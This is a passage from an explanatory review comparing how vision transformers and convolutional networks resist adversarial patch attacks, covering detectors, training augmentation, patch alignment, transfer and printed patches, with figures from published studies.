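| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

The patch in the last column was optimised only to attract attention in one layer, yet it did more damage to all four models than a patch optimised directly against the detector's output. On the ResNet-101 model without the finer grid, adding cross-entropy to the attention reward made no difference. These results are much stronger evidence that captured attention causes errors than the results for image classifiers, where cross-entropy alone caused most of the damage.

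The effect depends on patch size and on the CNN. With a 48 by 48 pixel patch, the attention reward alone worked no better than cross-entropy on either ResNet-50 model, but on the two ResNet-101 models it reduced average precision to 12.85 and 17.55, compared with 37.89 and 41.32 for cross-entropy.

Putting a CNN in front of the transformer therefore didn't protect DETR, and the choice of CNN made a large difference. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that large values from the CNN make the first encoder layer fragile. Their measurements of the trained weights are compatible with this. The query and key matrices in DETR's first encoder layer have a largest singular value of about 8, compared with 61 in ViT-B. That layer's weights amplify its inputs less, so the inputs themselves may make the layer easy to capture.

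The 100 images were probably easier than average. *Corrupting Attention* reports an average precision of 42.1 for the ResNet-50 version of DETR on all 5,000 validation images, compared with 53.00 on these 100. The absolute scores may not hold for the whole dataset, but a fall from 54.41 to 2.07 is too large to be explained by the choice of images.

### Would a CNN detector do better?

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR but no CNN detector, so their experiment can't show whether detection transformers resist patches better than CNN detectors. In the studies that tested both kinds, the transformers resisted better, but the attacks were weaker.

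*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) attacked three detectors using only the scores they return. By its strict criterion, the attack suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, both CNN detectors, but in 59.1% on YOLOS, which is based on a vision transformer. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) similarly found the transformer-based L-DETR more resilient than three YOLO models and an SSD detector under every attack it tried. Two of those YOLO models were "Tiny" versions, so size may have contributed to the difference.

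Attacks without gradients may make transformers look more robust than they are. When Lovisotto and colleagues attacked image classifiers with a random search, ResNet-50 kept 70.8% accuracy and ViT-B kept 49.8%. Under their gradient attack with cross-entropy loss and momentum, accuracy was about 22 points lower for ResNet-50 and 47 points lower for ViT-B. If detectors behave the same way, a transformer that looks safer in a black-box test could still be the easier target for an attacker who knows the model.

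There is little other evidence. The review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* found 26 papers that used a specific detector. YOLO models appeared in 21, and transformer-based or similar detectors in only four. The review suggests this imbalance is partly because most aerial attacks try to lower an "objectness" score, the detector's estimate that a location contains any object. Older YOLO models produce this score, but DETR doesn't. There still seems to be no white-box comparison of CNN and transformer detectors with matched training.

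### Deformable attention

Global attention is expensive on large images, so many later detectors replace it with deformable attention. Each query samples the image at only a few positions, often four per attention head. With $p_q$ as the query's reference position, the output of one head is

$$o_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\,v\big(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}\big).$$

Here $v(\cdot)$ is the value at a position, and $K$ is the number of samples. The model computes both the offsets $\Delta p_{qk}$ and the weights $A_{qk}$ from the query's own vector. There are no keys, so a patch can't attract attention by matching one key to many queries. It has to be where the queries already sample, or change their vectors so that their sampling positions move.

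Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, first tried an attack based mainly on Attention-Fool against Deformable DETR. It did little damage, even with larger patches. They then designed a loss for the sampling positions themselves. For chosen target positions $t_k$, the attacker minimises the average of

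$$\big\lVert p_q+\Delta p_{qk}-t_k\big\rVert^2$$

over queries, samples, heads and layers, and also tries to raise the attention scores of the samples. In the version with two cooperating patches, a source patch uses this loss to steer the sampling positions towards a target patch. The target patch's pixels then raise the detector's ordinary loss.

An attack by Alam and colleagues reduced Deformable DETR's average precision to 0 with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. They optimised the patches on 360 images and tested them on 40 others, so they didn't need a new patch for each image. Forty images is a small test set, but that result leaves little doubt that the attack works.

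The second patch was unnecessary, since a single patch that both attracted the sampling positions to itself and raised the detector's loss also reached zero. Patches that only moved the sampling positions had to be larger but could still do serious damage, so misdirected attention can be harmful here too. Distance seems to matter more than with DETR, since extra patches made the attack stronger and spreading them evenly worked better than placing them at random.

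Cooperating patches may help an attacker more when a system combines several cameras. Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which uses deformable attention to merge seven views of the same scene. Patches covering 0.1% of the total view area reduced its detection score to zero. The attack also worked when the source and target patches were in different cameras' views.

#### Does deformable attention block the older attacks?

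Whether these designs share the weakness depends on where the patch is. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised patches on DETR and tested them on five detectors derived from it. They centred each patch on a person and scaled it to 13% of the height of the person's box. On a pedestrian dataset, a patch made with an adapted version of Patch-Fool lowered Deformable DETR's average precision by 42.5 points, from 81.2 to 38.7. The same patch lowered the average precision of Anchor-DETR, which doesn't use deformable attention, by only 33.8 points.

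An attack designed for global attention did carry over to deformable attention. But an ordinary patch with no attention loss already lowered Deformable DETR's score by 36.5 points, which suggests most of the damage didn't depend on attracting attention. Alam and colleagues' finding may therefore hold for patches away from the objects without meaning the detector is safe from a patch worn by a person.

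Wang and colleagues got better results by rewarding attention only between the patch and the object it was on. They also tried to increase the patch's influence on the decoder's cross-attention. Their patch lowered average precision by 56.6 points on Deformable DETR and 64.4 on Anchor-DETR. The smallest drop, 38.5 points, was on DINO, a detector unrelated to the self-supervised model of the same name. This DINO used deformable attention and a Swin backbone instead of a ResNet, so its local attention may have helped it resist the patch. It may also have had less in common with the model they used to make the patches.

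DINO was not robust to faint changes across the whole image. *Corrupting Attention* used such changes to disrupt the attention weights of a DINO model with a large Swin backbone, without using the detection loss. Average precision fell from 56.8 to 1.44, while random noise of the same strength only lowered it to 56.2. This wasn't a patch attack, and the altered pixels may also have damaged the backbone's features. But the result suggests that deformable attention mainly stops one small region from drawing attention from every query, and does not make the attention weights themselves hard to disrupt.

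### Robot-control models

Some robot-control models use vision transformers to process camera images and a language model to interpret instructions. *DRIFT* showed that a patch could draw attention in one of these models away from the object named in the instruction. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a single patch that works on many such models, using the gradients of only one. Their loss pushes the image features away from their values without the patch, rewards attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and weakens the match between the image and the instruction.

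The resulting patch transferred across models, tasks and viewpoints, including in tests on physical robots. Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to similarities between the models' image features. A linear map from the attacked model's features explained about 65% of the variation in a target model's features. Attention may also have contributed, but a patch that disrupts shared features could transfer without capturing attention. The results show that patches remain a threat to systems built on vision transformers, but they don't show that a CNN encoder would make a robot safer.

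## Does the architecture or the training explain the difference?

Architecture and training both matter, and how much each matters depends on the attack. In one well-known test, differences in training explain the transformer's entire lead over a CNN. But training doesn't explain why transformers fail more often than CNNs when an attacker uses gradients to rewrite a whole image tile, because that gap also appears between models trained the same way.

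### What differs between two downloaded models

Before making their own comparison, Gu and colleagues listed how four popular families of models differ:

| Model | Type | Pretraining | Heavy augmentation | Input size (pixels) | Weight standardisation and group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CNN | no | no | 224 | no |
| BiT | CNN | yes | no | 480 | yes |
| ViT | transformer | yes | no | 224 or 384 | no |
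| DeiT | transformer | no | yes | 224 or 384 | no |

No CNN in this table has the same settings as a transformer. If a patch fools a downloaded DeiT more often than a downloaded ResNet, the cause could be attention or augmentation. The models often differ in size too. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier studies for comparing ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, to a ViT-B with about 86 million.

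Image preprocessing can also affect robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared eight sets of pretrained weights for the same ViT-B/16 architecture and found that the CLIP versions were the least robust to random noise. The main cause was the constants CLIP uses to rescale colour values, and replacing them with another common set made the models more robust. The study didn't test adversarial patches, but it shows that an effect of preprocessing could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

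Gu and colleagues tested two of the settings in the table in a small patch experiment, using ResNet-18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Weight standardisation rescales each filter's weights to a common mean and spread, and group normalisation does something similar to the outputs of groups of filters. With weight standardisation alone, a single patch had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation raised the rate to 71.1%, although accuracy without a patch hardly changed (93.6% and 93.8%). Input size had only a minor effect.

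That 20-point difference is about two thirds of the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 in Gu and colleagues' main experiment, even though both models here were ResNet-18. The exact figures may not carry over to ImageNet. Gu and colleagues also describe this as a change in training, but group normalisation is a layer of the network and could equally count as architecture.

### How augmentation removed the transformer's lead

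Bai and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. They trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave almost equal accuracy on clean images, 76.8% and 76.9%. At first they kept the usual recipe for each model. DeiT-small had three kinds of augmentation, and ResNet-50 had none of them:

- RandAug applies randomly chosen alterations, such as rotations and colour changes.
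- MixUp blends two whole photographs, like overlapping transparencies, and blends their labels too.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another.

They then attacked both models with the Texture Patch Attack from *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which uses only the scores a model returns and doesn't need its gradients. Yang and colleagues first used VGG19, an older CNN, to build a dictionary of 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each photograph, a small network then learns by trial and error where to put a square, which texture to use and which part of that texture to copy. Its reward rises as the model's confidence in the correct class falls. If the model still classifies the photograph correctly, the attack adds another square, up to a fixed number.

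Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-small kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that augmentation was responsible, so they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three kinds:

| Model | Augmentation | No patches | Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
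| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-small | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone closed the 28-point gap. Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered accuracy under attack by more than nine points. This may be because many training programs apply either MixUp or CutMix to each batch of images, so a model that uses both trains on fewer CutMix images.

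The fairest comparison is the row with all three augmentations, where ResNet-50 leads by only 0.9 points. ResNet-50's 52.4% is the best result from eight versions of the model, whereas DeiT-small had only one version. When Bai and colleagues allowed ten patches instead of four, ResNet-50 scored 34.5%, 5.6 points ahead of DeiT-small. They conclude that transformers are no more robust to patches than CNNs, and their results support this for the Texture Patch Attack. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review, still relies on their study to correct earlier, unfair comparisons.

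Bai and colleagues report no matching test of DeiT-small without CutMix. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because DeiT-small becomes much less accurate without heavy augmentation. So we know that augmentation can make a CNN as robust as this transformer, but not how much of the transformer's robustness comes from augmentation.

### Why practice with CutMix helps

CutMix comes from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, who wanted CNNs to use the whole of an object instead of just its most distinctive part. It combines two training photographs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and their labels, $y_A$ and $y_B$:

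$$\tilde x = M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B .$$

The mask $M$ is zero inside a random rectangle and one elsewhere. $\lambda$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. For example, if a piece of a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat.

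The first formula has the same form as the one for a patch attack, with a second photograph in place of the attacker's pixels. The second formula sets the label in proportion to area, so the model learns how much weight to give the pasted region. If the second photograph covers 10% of the image, the original class still gets 90% of the label. The Texture Patch Attack pastes in textures typical of particular classes, which are quite similar to the regions pasted into thousands of CutMix training images.

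CutMix pastes only pieces of ordinary photographs into training images, so it doesn't expose a model to patches optimised with gradients. It may help somewhat against such patches, but a single optimised tile still fooled DeiT-small, whose training recipe includes CutMix, on 61.5% of images in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

Yun and colleagues' robustness tests didn't include optimised patches. When they blacked out the centre or edges of images, CutMix made ResNet-50 much more robust, almost as robust as Cutout did by training it on images with a blank square. This is further evidence that the ordinary ResNet-50's trouble with black squares comes largely from its training. They also tried a faint whole-image attack that takes a single gradient step, which left ResNet-50 with 8.2% accuracy after ordinary training, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with MixUp and 31.0% with CutMix. A single step is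 a weak attack, so these figures provide little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who keeps searching.

Some changes to training don't help. Yang and colleagues' texture attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained on images with repainted textures from 73.7% to 0.5%, about the same as for ordinary networks. They had expected this kind of training, which Naseer and colleagues used for some of their models, to make the attack less effective.

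### Why do the two matched comparisons disagree?

Gu and colleagues also trained their CNNs with the transformers' recipe, but their CNNs resisted patches far better than the transformers did, whereas in the other study the two were level. In both studies, the transformers had no lead once training was similar.

The strength of the attack may have affected the comparison. The Texture Patch Attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy in Bai and colleagues' tests, but with only 0.3% in the original paper by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues allowed four patches of 4% each, or 16% of the image, but their attack used only about 5% on average, so Bai and colleagues' tighter limit on area probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A more thorough search might have sharply lowered the accuracy of DeiT-small and the retrained ResNet-50 too, and we can't tell which would have lost more.

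However, strength alone doesn't explain why the attacks affect the two architectures so differently. Converting Bai and colleagues' results to approximate fooling rates makes this visible:

| Attack | Share of image | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 with similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture patches, without gradients | up to 10% | 38% | 36% |
| One tile, with gradients | 0.5% | 61.5% | 30.6% |

The gradient attack fooled DeiT-small far more often (61.5% versus 38%) with about a twentieth of the patch area, but it fooled ResNet-50 slightly less often. The studies used different models and test images, so small differences mean little, but the difference for DeiT-small is large.

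The most likely explanation is that the gradient attack exploits a weakness that the texture attack can't easily reach. An attacker with gradients can search for pixels that give a token a harmful key or value. A dictionary of textures contains few of the possible patterns, and its squares may not line up with the transformer's tiles. The textures also come from a CNN, which might make them more effective against other CNNs.

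The architecture probably explains much of the CNN's lead under the gradient attack. Gu and colleagues used a training recipe designed for DeiT, so it's unlikely to have put DeiT at a disadvantage. The recipe could still have protected ResNet-50 more than it protected DeiT, since Bai and colleagues showed how much a CNN can gain from augmentation. But ResNet-50 also beat DeiT-small under whole-tile attacks in Fu and colleagues' study, which used the official ResNet weights, so the CNN's lead doesn't depend on training it with DeiT's recipe.

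Training explains less of the difference on photographs that no attacker has altered. Bai and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that are hard to classify. DeiT-small scored 12.2%, ResNet-50 3.2%, and the best retrained ResNet-50 6.3%. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-small's outputs raised its score to only 5.2%. They conclude that the transformer's advantage on unfamiliar images comes mainly from its architecture. Gu and colleagues similarly found that DeiT handled naturally corrupted tiles better even when the training recipes matched.

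### What remains under a stronger attack

The CNN's lead over DeiT nearly disappears when the attacker searches hard enough. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, attacked 1,000 photographs with a 16 by 16 pixel patch. For each photograph, they ran 20 gradient steps at each of 365 positions, then another 480 at each of the most promising fifth, for a total of roughly 42,000 steps, compared with 250 in Patch-Fool. They also used a different loss, the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

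DeiT-small's accuracy fell to 0.0% and ResNet-50's to 1.2%. Fu and colleagues had reported 6.25% and 24.00% for one tile, on a different set of images. So almost every photograph has some patch position and pattern that fools ResNet-50 as well. Much of the gap in the earlier studies therefore reflects how much harder it is to find a successful patch for ResNet-50.

This difficulty still matters in practice, because an attacker who can't choose the position, or can't run tens of thousands of steps, may find ResNet-50 much harder to fool. A search over positions should also help most against ResNets, because their weak spots are concentrated near the centre. Croce and Hein showed that one fixed-position result for a transformer was too optimistic. With the patch in the top left corner, Lovisotto and colleagues left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy, and Croce and Hein reduced this to 0%. ResNet-50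 kept 49.0% accuracy with the patch in that position, but without the same test it's unclear how much of that would remain.

The most robust of the three undefended models was XCiT-S, with 4.1% accuracy under attack. XCiT is a transformer, but it computes attention between feature channels instead of tokens, and uses convolutions to pass information between neighbouring tiles. Croce and Hein take its result as evidence that transformers aren't necessarily more vulnerable to patches. The result supports that modest claim, but the three models were downloaded and had different training recipes, and all of them failed on more than 95% of images.

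### Does training on attacked images change the ranking?

Ranking the models isn't very informative when they all score close to zero. Adversarially trained models keep more accuracy under attack, so they are easier to compare. The studies covered here trained their models against faint changes to the whole image, so patches were a new kind of attack for those models.

Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-tiny was nearly as accurate as ResNet-18 with one tile but fell behind with two. ResNet-18 stayed ahead with three tiles (6.09% to 2.64%) and four (2.69% to 0.72%). DeiT-tiny was more accurate without a patch (66.35% to 60.13%), so ResNet-18's lead is slightly larger when measured by fooling rate. With one tile, the fooling rate was about 61% for ResNet-18 and 66% for DeiT-tiny.

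Adversarial training against faint whole-image changes only partly protected DeiT-tiny from patches. It raised the model's accuracy by almost 42 points under a faint whole-image attack, from 0.08% to 41.83%, but by only about 18 points under the one-tile attack. Training against even fainter changes, with a limit of 2/255 instead of 4/255, protected slightly less well against the patch, with 19.75% accuracy instead of 22.48%.

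Croce and Hein got a different ranking with their one-patch attack. The table also includes accuracy under faint changes to the whole image, the attack that these models had trained against:

| Adversarially trained model | Type | Clean accuracy | Faint whole-image changes | One patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained by Bai and colleagues | CNN | 68.2% | 36.7% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | CNN | 68.9% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
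| ResNet-50, modified | CNN | 69.9% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 70.7% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| DeiT-small | transformer | 66.4% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | transformer | 72.8% | 41.7% | 18.7% |

Here DeiT-small beats every version of ResNet-50 and roughly ties with ConvNeXt-T. With 1,000 images, the half-point gap between DeiT-small and ConvNeXt-T could easily be chance, but DeiT-small's seven-point lead over the first ResNet-50 is probably real.

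Fu and colleagues may have found no such lead because they tested smaller models and because their attack chose one tile in advance, which would favour a ResNet, instead of searching hundreds of positions. Croce and Hein didn't test several patches at once, the setting in which Fu and colleagues' CNN was clearly ahead. So adversarial training can remove or even reverse the CNN's advantage against a single patch, but the evidence for two or more patches still favours the CNN.

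### Which parts of the architecture matter?

CNNs and transformers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with convolution or attention, such as the activation function, a simple operation that a network applies to its internal values. ResNets normally use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth function called GELU. After adversarial training, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 32.26% accuracy under a strong whole-image attack, and DeiT-small kept 40.32%. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 40.27%, nearly matching DeiT-small.

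Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt. Their modified ResNet-50 uses the GELU activation function, a first layer that cuts the image into separate squares, as a transformer does, and later filters that each work on a single channel. In this experiment, which used shorter training, these three modifications raised accuracy under faint whole-image changes from 28.1% to 35.0%. The complete ConvNeXt-T reached 37.9%.

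The same changes helped little against patches. In the table above, the modified ResNet-50 is more than seven points ahead of the retrained one under faint changes, but less than one point ahead under a patch. The retrained model already had GELU, so this comparison covers only the other two features. ConvNeXt-T is almost five points better than the modified ResNet-50 against the patch. Something else in its design seems to help, but Croce and Hein didn't test the individual steps with patches, so we don't know what.

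### Newer CNNs and larger pretraining

Research on other kinds of robustness also suggests that the choice of CNN matters. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found that ConvNeXt could be as robust as leading transformers to changes in the kind of image, with no clear winner. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that CNNs with a few design elements borrowed from transformers can be more robust than transformers. Neither study was about patches. Joshi and colleagues did attack newer models of both kinds with patches, but they used downloaded models with different training recipes. Apart from Croce and Hein's work with adversarially trained models, no study seems to have trained ConvNeXt and a plain transformer in the same way and then attacked both with gradient-optimised patches.

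Pretraining clearly matters, but the direction of its effect varies between tests. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, the pretrained ViT-B was easier to fool than DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained on ImageNet alone. But in Joshi and colleagues' one-tile tests, a ViT did better than DeiT III-base. *Vision Transformers* (2025) also found large differences between pretrained transformers when tested with realistic patches made on CNNs.

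Learning without labels doesn't seem to solve the problem either. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), earlier research found that several self-supervised models, including DINO, cope better with ordinary image corruption. But DINO's training made classifiers no safer from adversarial examples than training with labels did. Those tests weren't specific to patches. A controlled comparison would pretrain the same transformer with and without labels on the same images, then attack both versions with patches.

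## Do the results hold for misaligned, transferred and printed patches?

The results hold only in part. A patch optimised for one tile of a transformer's grid usually stops working if it moves by a single pixel, but an attacker who plans for misalignment can still often fool transformers. Few studies have tested printed patches on both transformers and convolutional networks, and none found so far compares the two under properly matched conditions.

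Most white-box experiments paste the patch into an image file, exactly over a tile. An attacker with a printed patch has much less control. If a camera's view is 60 degrees wide and the model receives a picture 224 pixels across, turning the camera by about 0.3 degrees moves the scene by one pixel. A printed square also has to be at one particular distance to appear exactly 16 pixels wide, and even at that distance, only one in 256 whole-pixel positions lines up with the tile grid.

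### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues optimised a one-tile patch for each image, then moved it without optimising it again. These are the fooling rates after the move:

| Move | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2.54% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 16 pixels | 29.15% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 0.31% |
| 32 pixels | 18.19% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 0.48% |
| 1 pixel along both axes | 2.11% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
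| 16 pixels along both axes | 21.23% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 0.35% |

A move of exactly one tile does far less harm to the attack than a move of one pixel, because of how a transformer computes its tokens. Leaving out colour and the position vector, the token for an attacked tile is

$$t=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}E_{r,c}\,\delta_{r,c},$$

where $\delta_{r,c}$ is the attacker's pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, and $E_{r,c}$ is the vector of learned weights for that place in the tile. If the patch moves 16 pixels, the next tile receives the same pixels in the same order and produces the same $t$. If it moves one pixel to the right, the original tile's token becomes

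$$t'=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{c=1}^{15}E_{r,c+1}\,\delta_{r,c}+\sum_{r=1}^{16}E_{r,1}\,x_r ,$$

where $x_r$ are the pixels of the photograph that the move uncovers. Fifteen sixteenths of the patch is still in the tile, but each pixel now meets the weights meant for its neighbour. Optimised patches tend to look like noise, with little similarity between neighbouring pixels, so the sum comes out quite differently.

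Moving the patch by even one tile cut DeiT-small's fooling rate from 61.5% to 8.43%. After the move, the token has a new position vector, and the patch covers a different part of the photograph.

The ResNet patches failed wherever they were moved, which is a little surprising because a CNN uses the same filters everywhere. ResNet-50 shrinks the image 32-fold by its last layers, so a 32-pixel shift lines up with all of its internal grids, yet the patch then fooled it on only 0.48% of images. This is probably because a CNN's filters mix the patch with the pixels around it from the first layer on, so the attack tunes the patch to its surroundings. A transformer's token, by contrast, initially depends only on the pixels inside its tile.

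Gu and colleagues repeated the test with patches of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. Moving the finished patch 16 pixels gave a fooling rate of 54% for DeiT-tiny and 34.5% for DeiT-small, but only 11.5% for ResNet-18 and 5.75% for ResNet-50. Moving it 4 pixels, off the transformers' grid, gave 12.75% for DeiT-tiny and 11.25% for ResNet-18, while DeiT-small (5.25%) did slightly better than ResNet-50 (6.25%). The transformers' extra weakness almost disappeared in this second case, and many of the remaining errors may come from covering a quarter of the image.

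### Optimising a patch off the grid

An attacker can optimise a patch for a misaligned position, so a finished patch that fails after being moved doesn't show that misaligned patches are harmless. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, the fooling rate for DeiT-small was 47.9%, down from 61.5% for patches aligned with its grid. They report that transformers were still easier to fool than ResNets but give no ResNet figure for this test. ResNet-50's rate was 30.6% for patches on DeiT's grid and was probably similar at random positions, because ResNets don't use that grid. If so, misalignment cut the gap between the two models from about 31 percentage points to about 17.

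A more thorough search removes even that protection. Of the 365 positions that Croce and Hein tried on each photograph, 196 lined up with the tile grid and 169 were centred where four tiles meet. Aligned patches raised DeiT-small's loss much more than misaligned ones, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% with either kind alone. ResNet-50 kept 1.8% accuracy against the misaligned patches.

An attacker who can choose where to place the patch can evidently fool DeiT-small with partial control of four neighbouring tiles. Against some models, this works better than full control of one tile. XCiT-S kept 6.7% accuracy against aligned patches and 4.9% against misaligned ones, and the adversarially trained DeiT-small kept 24.7% and 22.5%. These differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, but neither suggests that misalignment protects the model.

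### One patch for every position

In both of those experiments, the attacker knew where the patch would be. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* drops that assumption. Its G-Patch is a targeted patch that is meant to work on any photograph and at any position.

A small convolutional network, the generator, turns random noise into a patch. The training program pastes the patch at a random position on a photograph and shows the result to the victim model, whose weights never change. It then adjusts the generator so that the victim gives the attacker's chosen class a higher probability. After 40 passes through the data, the attacker keeps the best patch. These are the shares of originally correct images that each model then put in the chosen class:

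| Side of patch | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The patches are much larger than a tile, which solves part of the alignment problem. Wherever a 48-pixel square lands, it completely covers at least four of ViT-B/16's tiles, so the attacker always controls several whole tokens. A 64-pixel square covers at least nine tiles, and an 80-pixel square at least 16. But the content of those tiles changes with every one-pixel shift, so one pattern has to work at 256 different offsets. That may be why the smallest patch did so badly on the two ViTs, although it had nine times the area of a tile.

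So a patch can fool transformers without being aligned, but one that must work anywhere on any photograph seems to need far more area than the 0.5% that is enough in tailored attacks. The study tested no CNN, so its results can't show which family resists such patches better. It also doesn't compare the generator with Brown and colleagues' older method, which also averages over random positions, so it's unclear whether the generator itself helps.

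### Do patches transfer between the two families?

Small patches tailored to one model hardly transfer to others. Gu and colleagues applied one-tile patches made for one of their four models to the other three, and the fooling rate never exceeded 2.2%. The rates were higher with patches of 112 by 112 pixels, for example 5.5% and 11.75% for two pairs of models. But large patches moved off the grid had about the same rates, so much of the increase may again come from hiding a quarter of the image. Testing an unoptimised patch of the same size would have shown how much.

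These patches were also poorly suited to transfer, since each was made for a single photograph. One-tile patches made for DeiT-tiny fooled the same model only 6.4% of the time when used on other photographs. An attacker who needs a patch to transfer would normally optimise it on many images and several models.

#### A method that transferred, and perhaps not a patch

Cools and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers*, report much higher success rates. They adapted a method for hiding people from CNN detectors with patterns that look realistic on clothing. During optimisation, the program rotates, resizes and shears the patch and adds folds like the creases in fabric. The targets were four versions of ViT-B/16 that the researchers had fine-tuned to decide whether an image shows a person:

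| Pretraining | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 40.04% |
| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 66.40% |
| DINOv3, without labels | 65.17% |
| DINO, without labels | 99.97% |

The paper presents this as transfer from CNNs to transformers, and its introduction describes making patches on the CNN detector YOLOv5 and then moving them to transformers. But the loss uses the classifier's own probability for "person", and the results list a separate number of optimisation steps for each target model, which suggests that the researchers optimised a new patch on each transformer. If so, only the technique had to transfer from CNNs. The clearest example of a patch transferring between models comes from a single photograph, on which a patch made for one ViT lowered another ViT's probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

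Cools and colleagues ran the whole test digitally and did not try the same attack on a CNN classifier. The patches were also huge, at 30% to 60% of the original image size, and a plain grey square that big might also hide many people. The researchers leave a comparison with random noise to future work. The success rate also counts people the model would have missed anyway. In the ordinary test after fine-tuning, the DINOv3 model missed about 31% of people with no patch, so the attack's 65.17% success rate against it is hard to interpret.

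#### A generator tested on both families

In contrast, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested CNNs and transformers with the same attack, though again only digitally. Their generator starts from an ordinary-looking picture and alters it so that the victim predicts a chosen class, while two further losses keep the result close to the original picture. They placed the patch at random, in the centre, or where a heatmap from a ResNet-50 showed the strongest evidence for the chosen class. These are the attack success rates for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image:

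| Model | Type | Heatmap | Centre | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 97.75% | 4.75% | 4.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 99.71% | 91.51% | 29.46% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 98.38% | 96.74% | 2.66% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 95.35% | 65.88% | 22.26% |
| Swin-B | transformer, local attention | 99.30% | 67.78% | 6.71% |

With the heatmap, the attack succeeded against every model in the table almost every time, and at 64 by 64 pixels every success rate was above 99.5%. These rates are too close to 100% to show whether transformers resist the attack better than CNNs. With the patch in the centre, the success rates for the two CNNs differ more than those for any two transformers.

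The smaller figures don't support strong conclusions. In the published results for random placement at this size, ViT-L/16 and another transformer, ViT-B/32, have the same two percentages. For a 64-pixel patch in the centre, the figure for ViT-B/16 is 79.89% in one set of results and 99.89% in another, apparently for the same test.

Kazoom and colleagues call their attack black-box, but an attacker would need at least the victim model's scores and apparently its gradients. The generator's loss includes the victim's probability for the chosen class, and training follows the gradient of that loss. The choice of location did transfer, since a heatmap from a CNN also picked out places where patches worked on transformers.

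### What changes in front of a camera?

Printing weakens patches for reasons unrelated to tiles. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a patch was stronger in digital form than in print. Brightness affected the printed patch but had little effect on the digital one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which used photographs of 30 kinds of patch, the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

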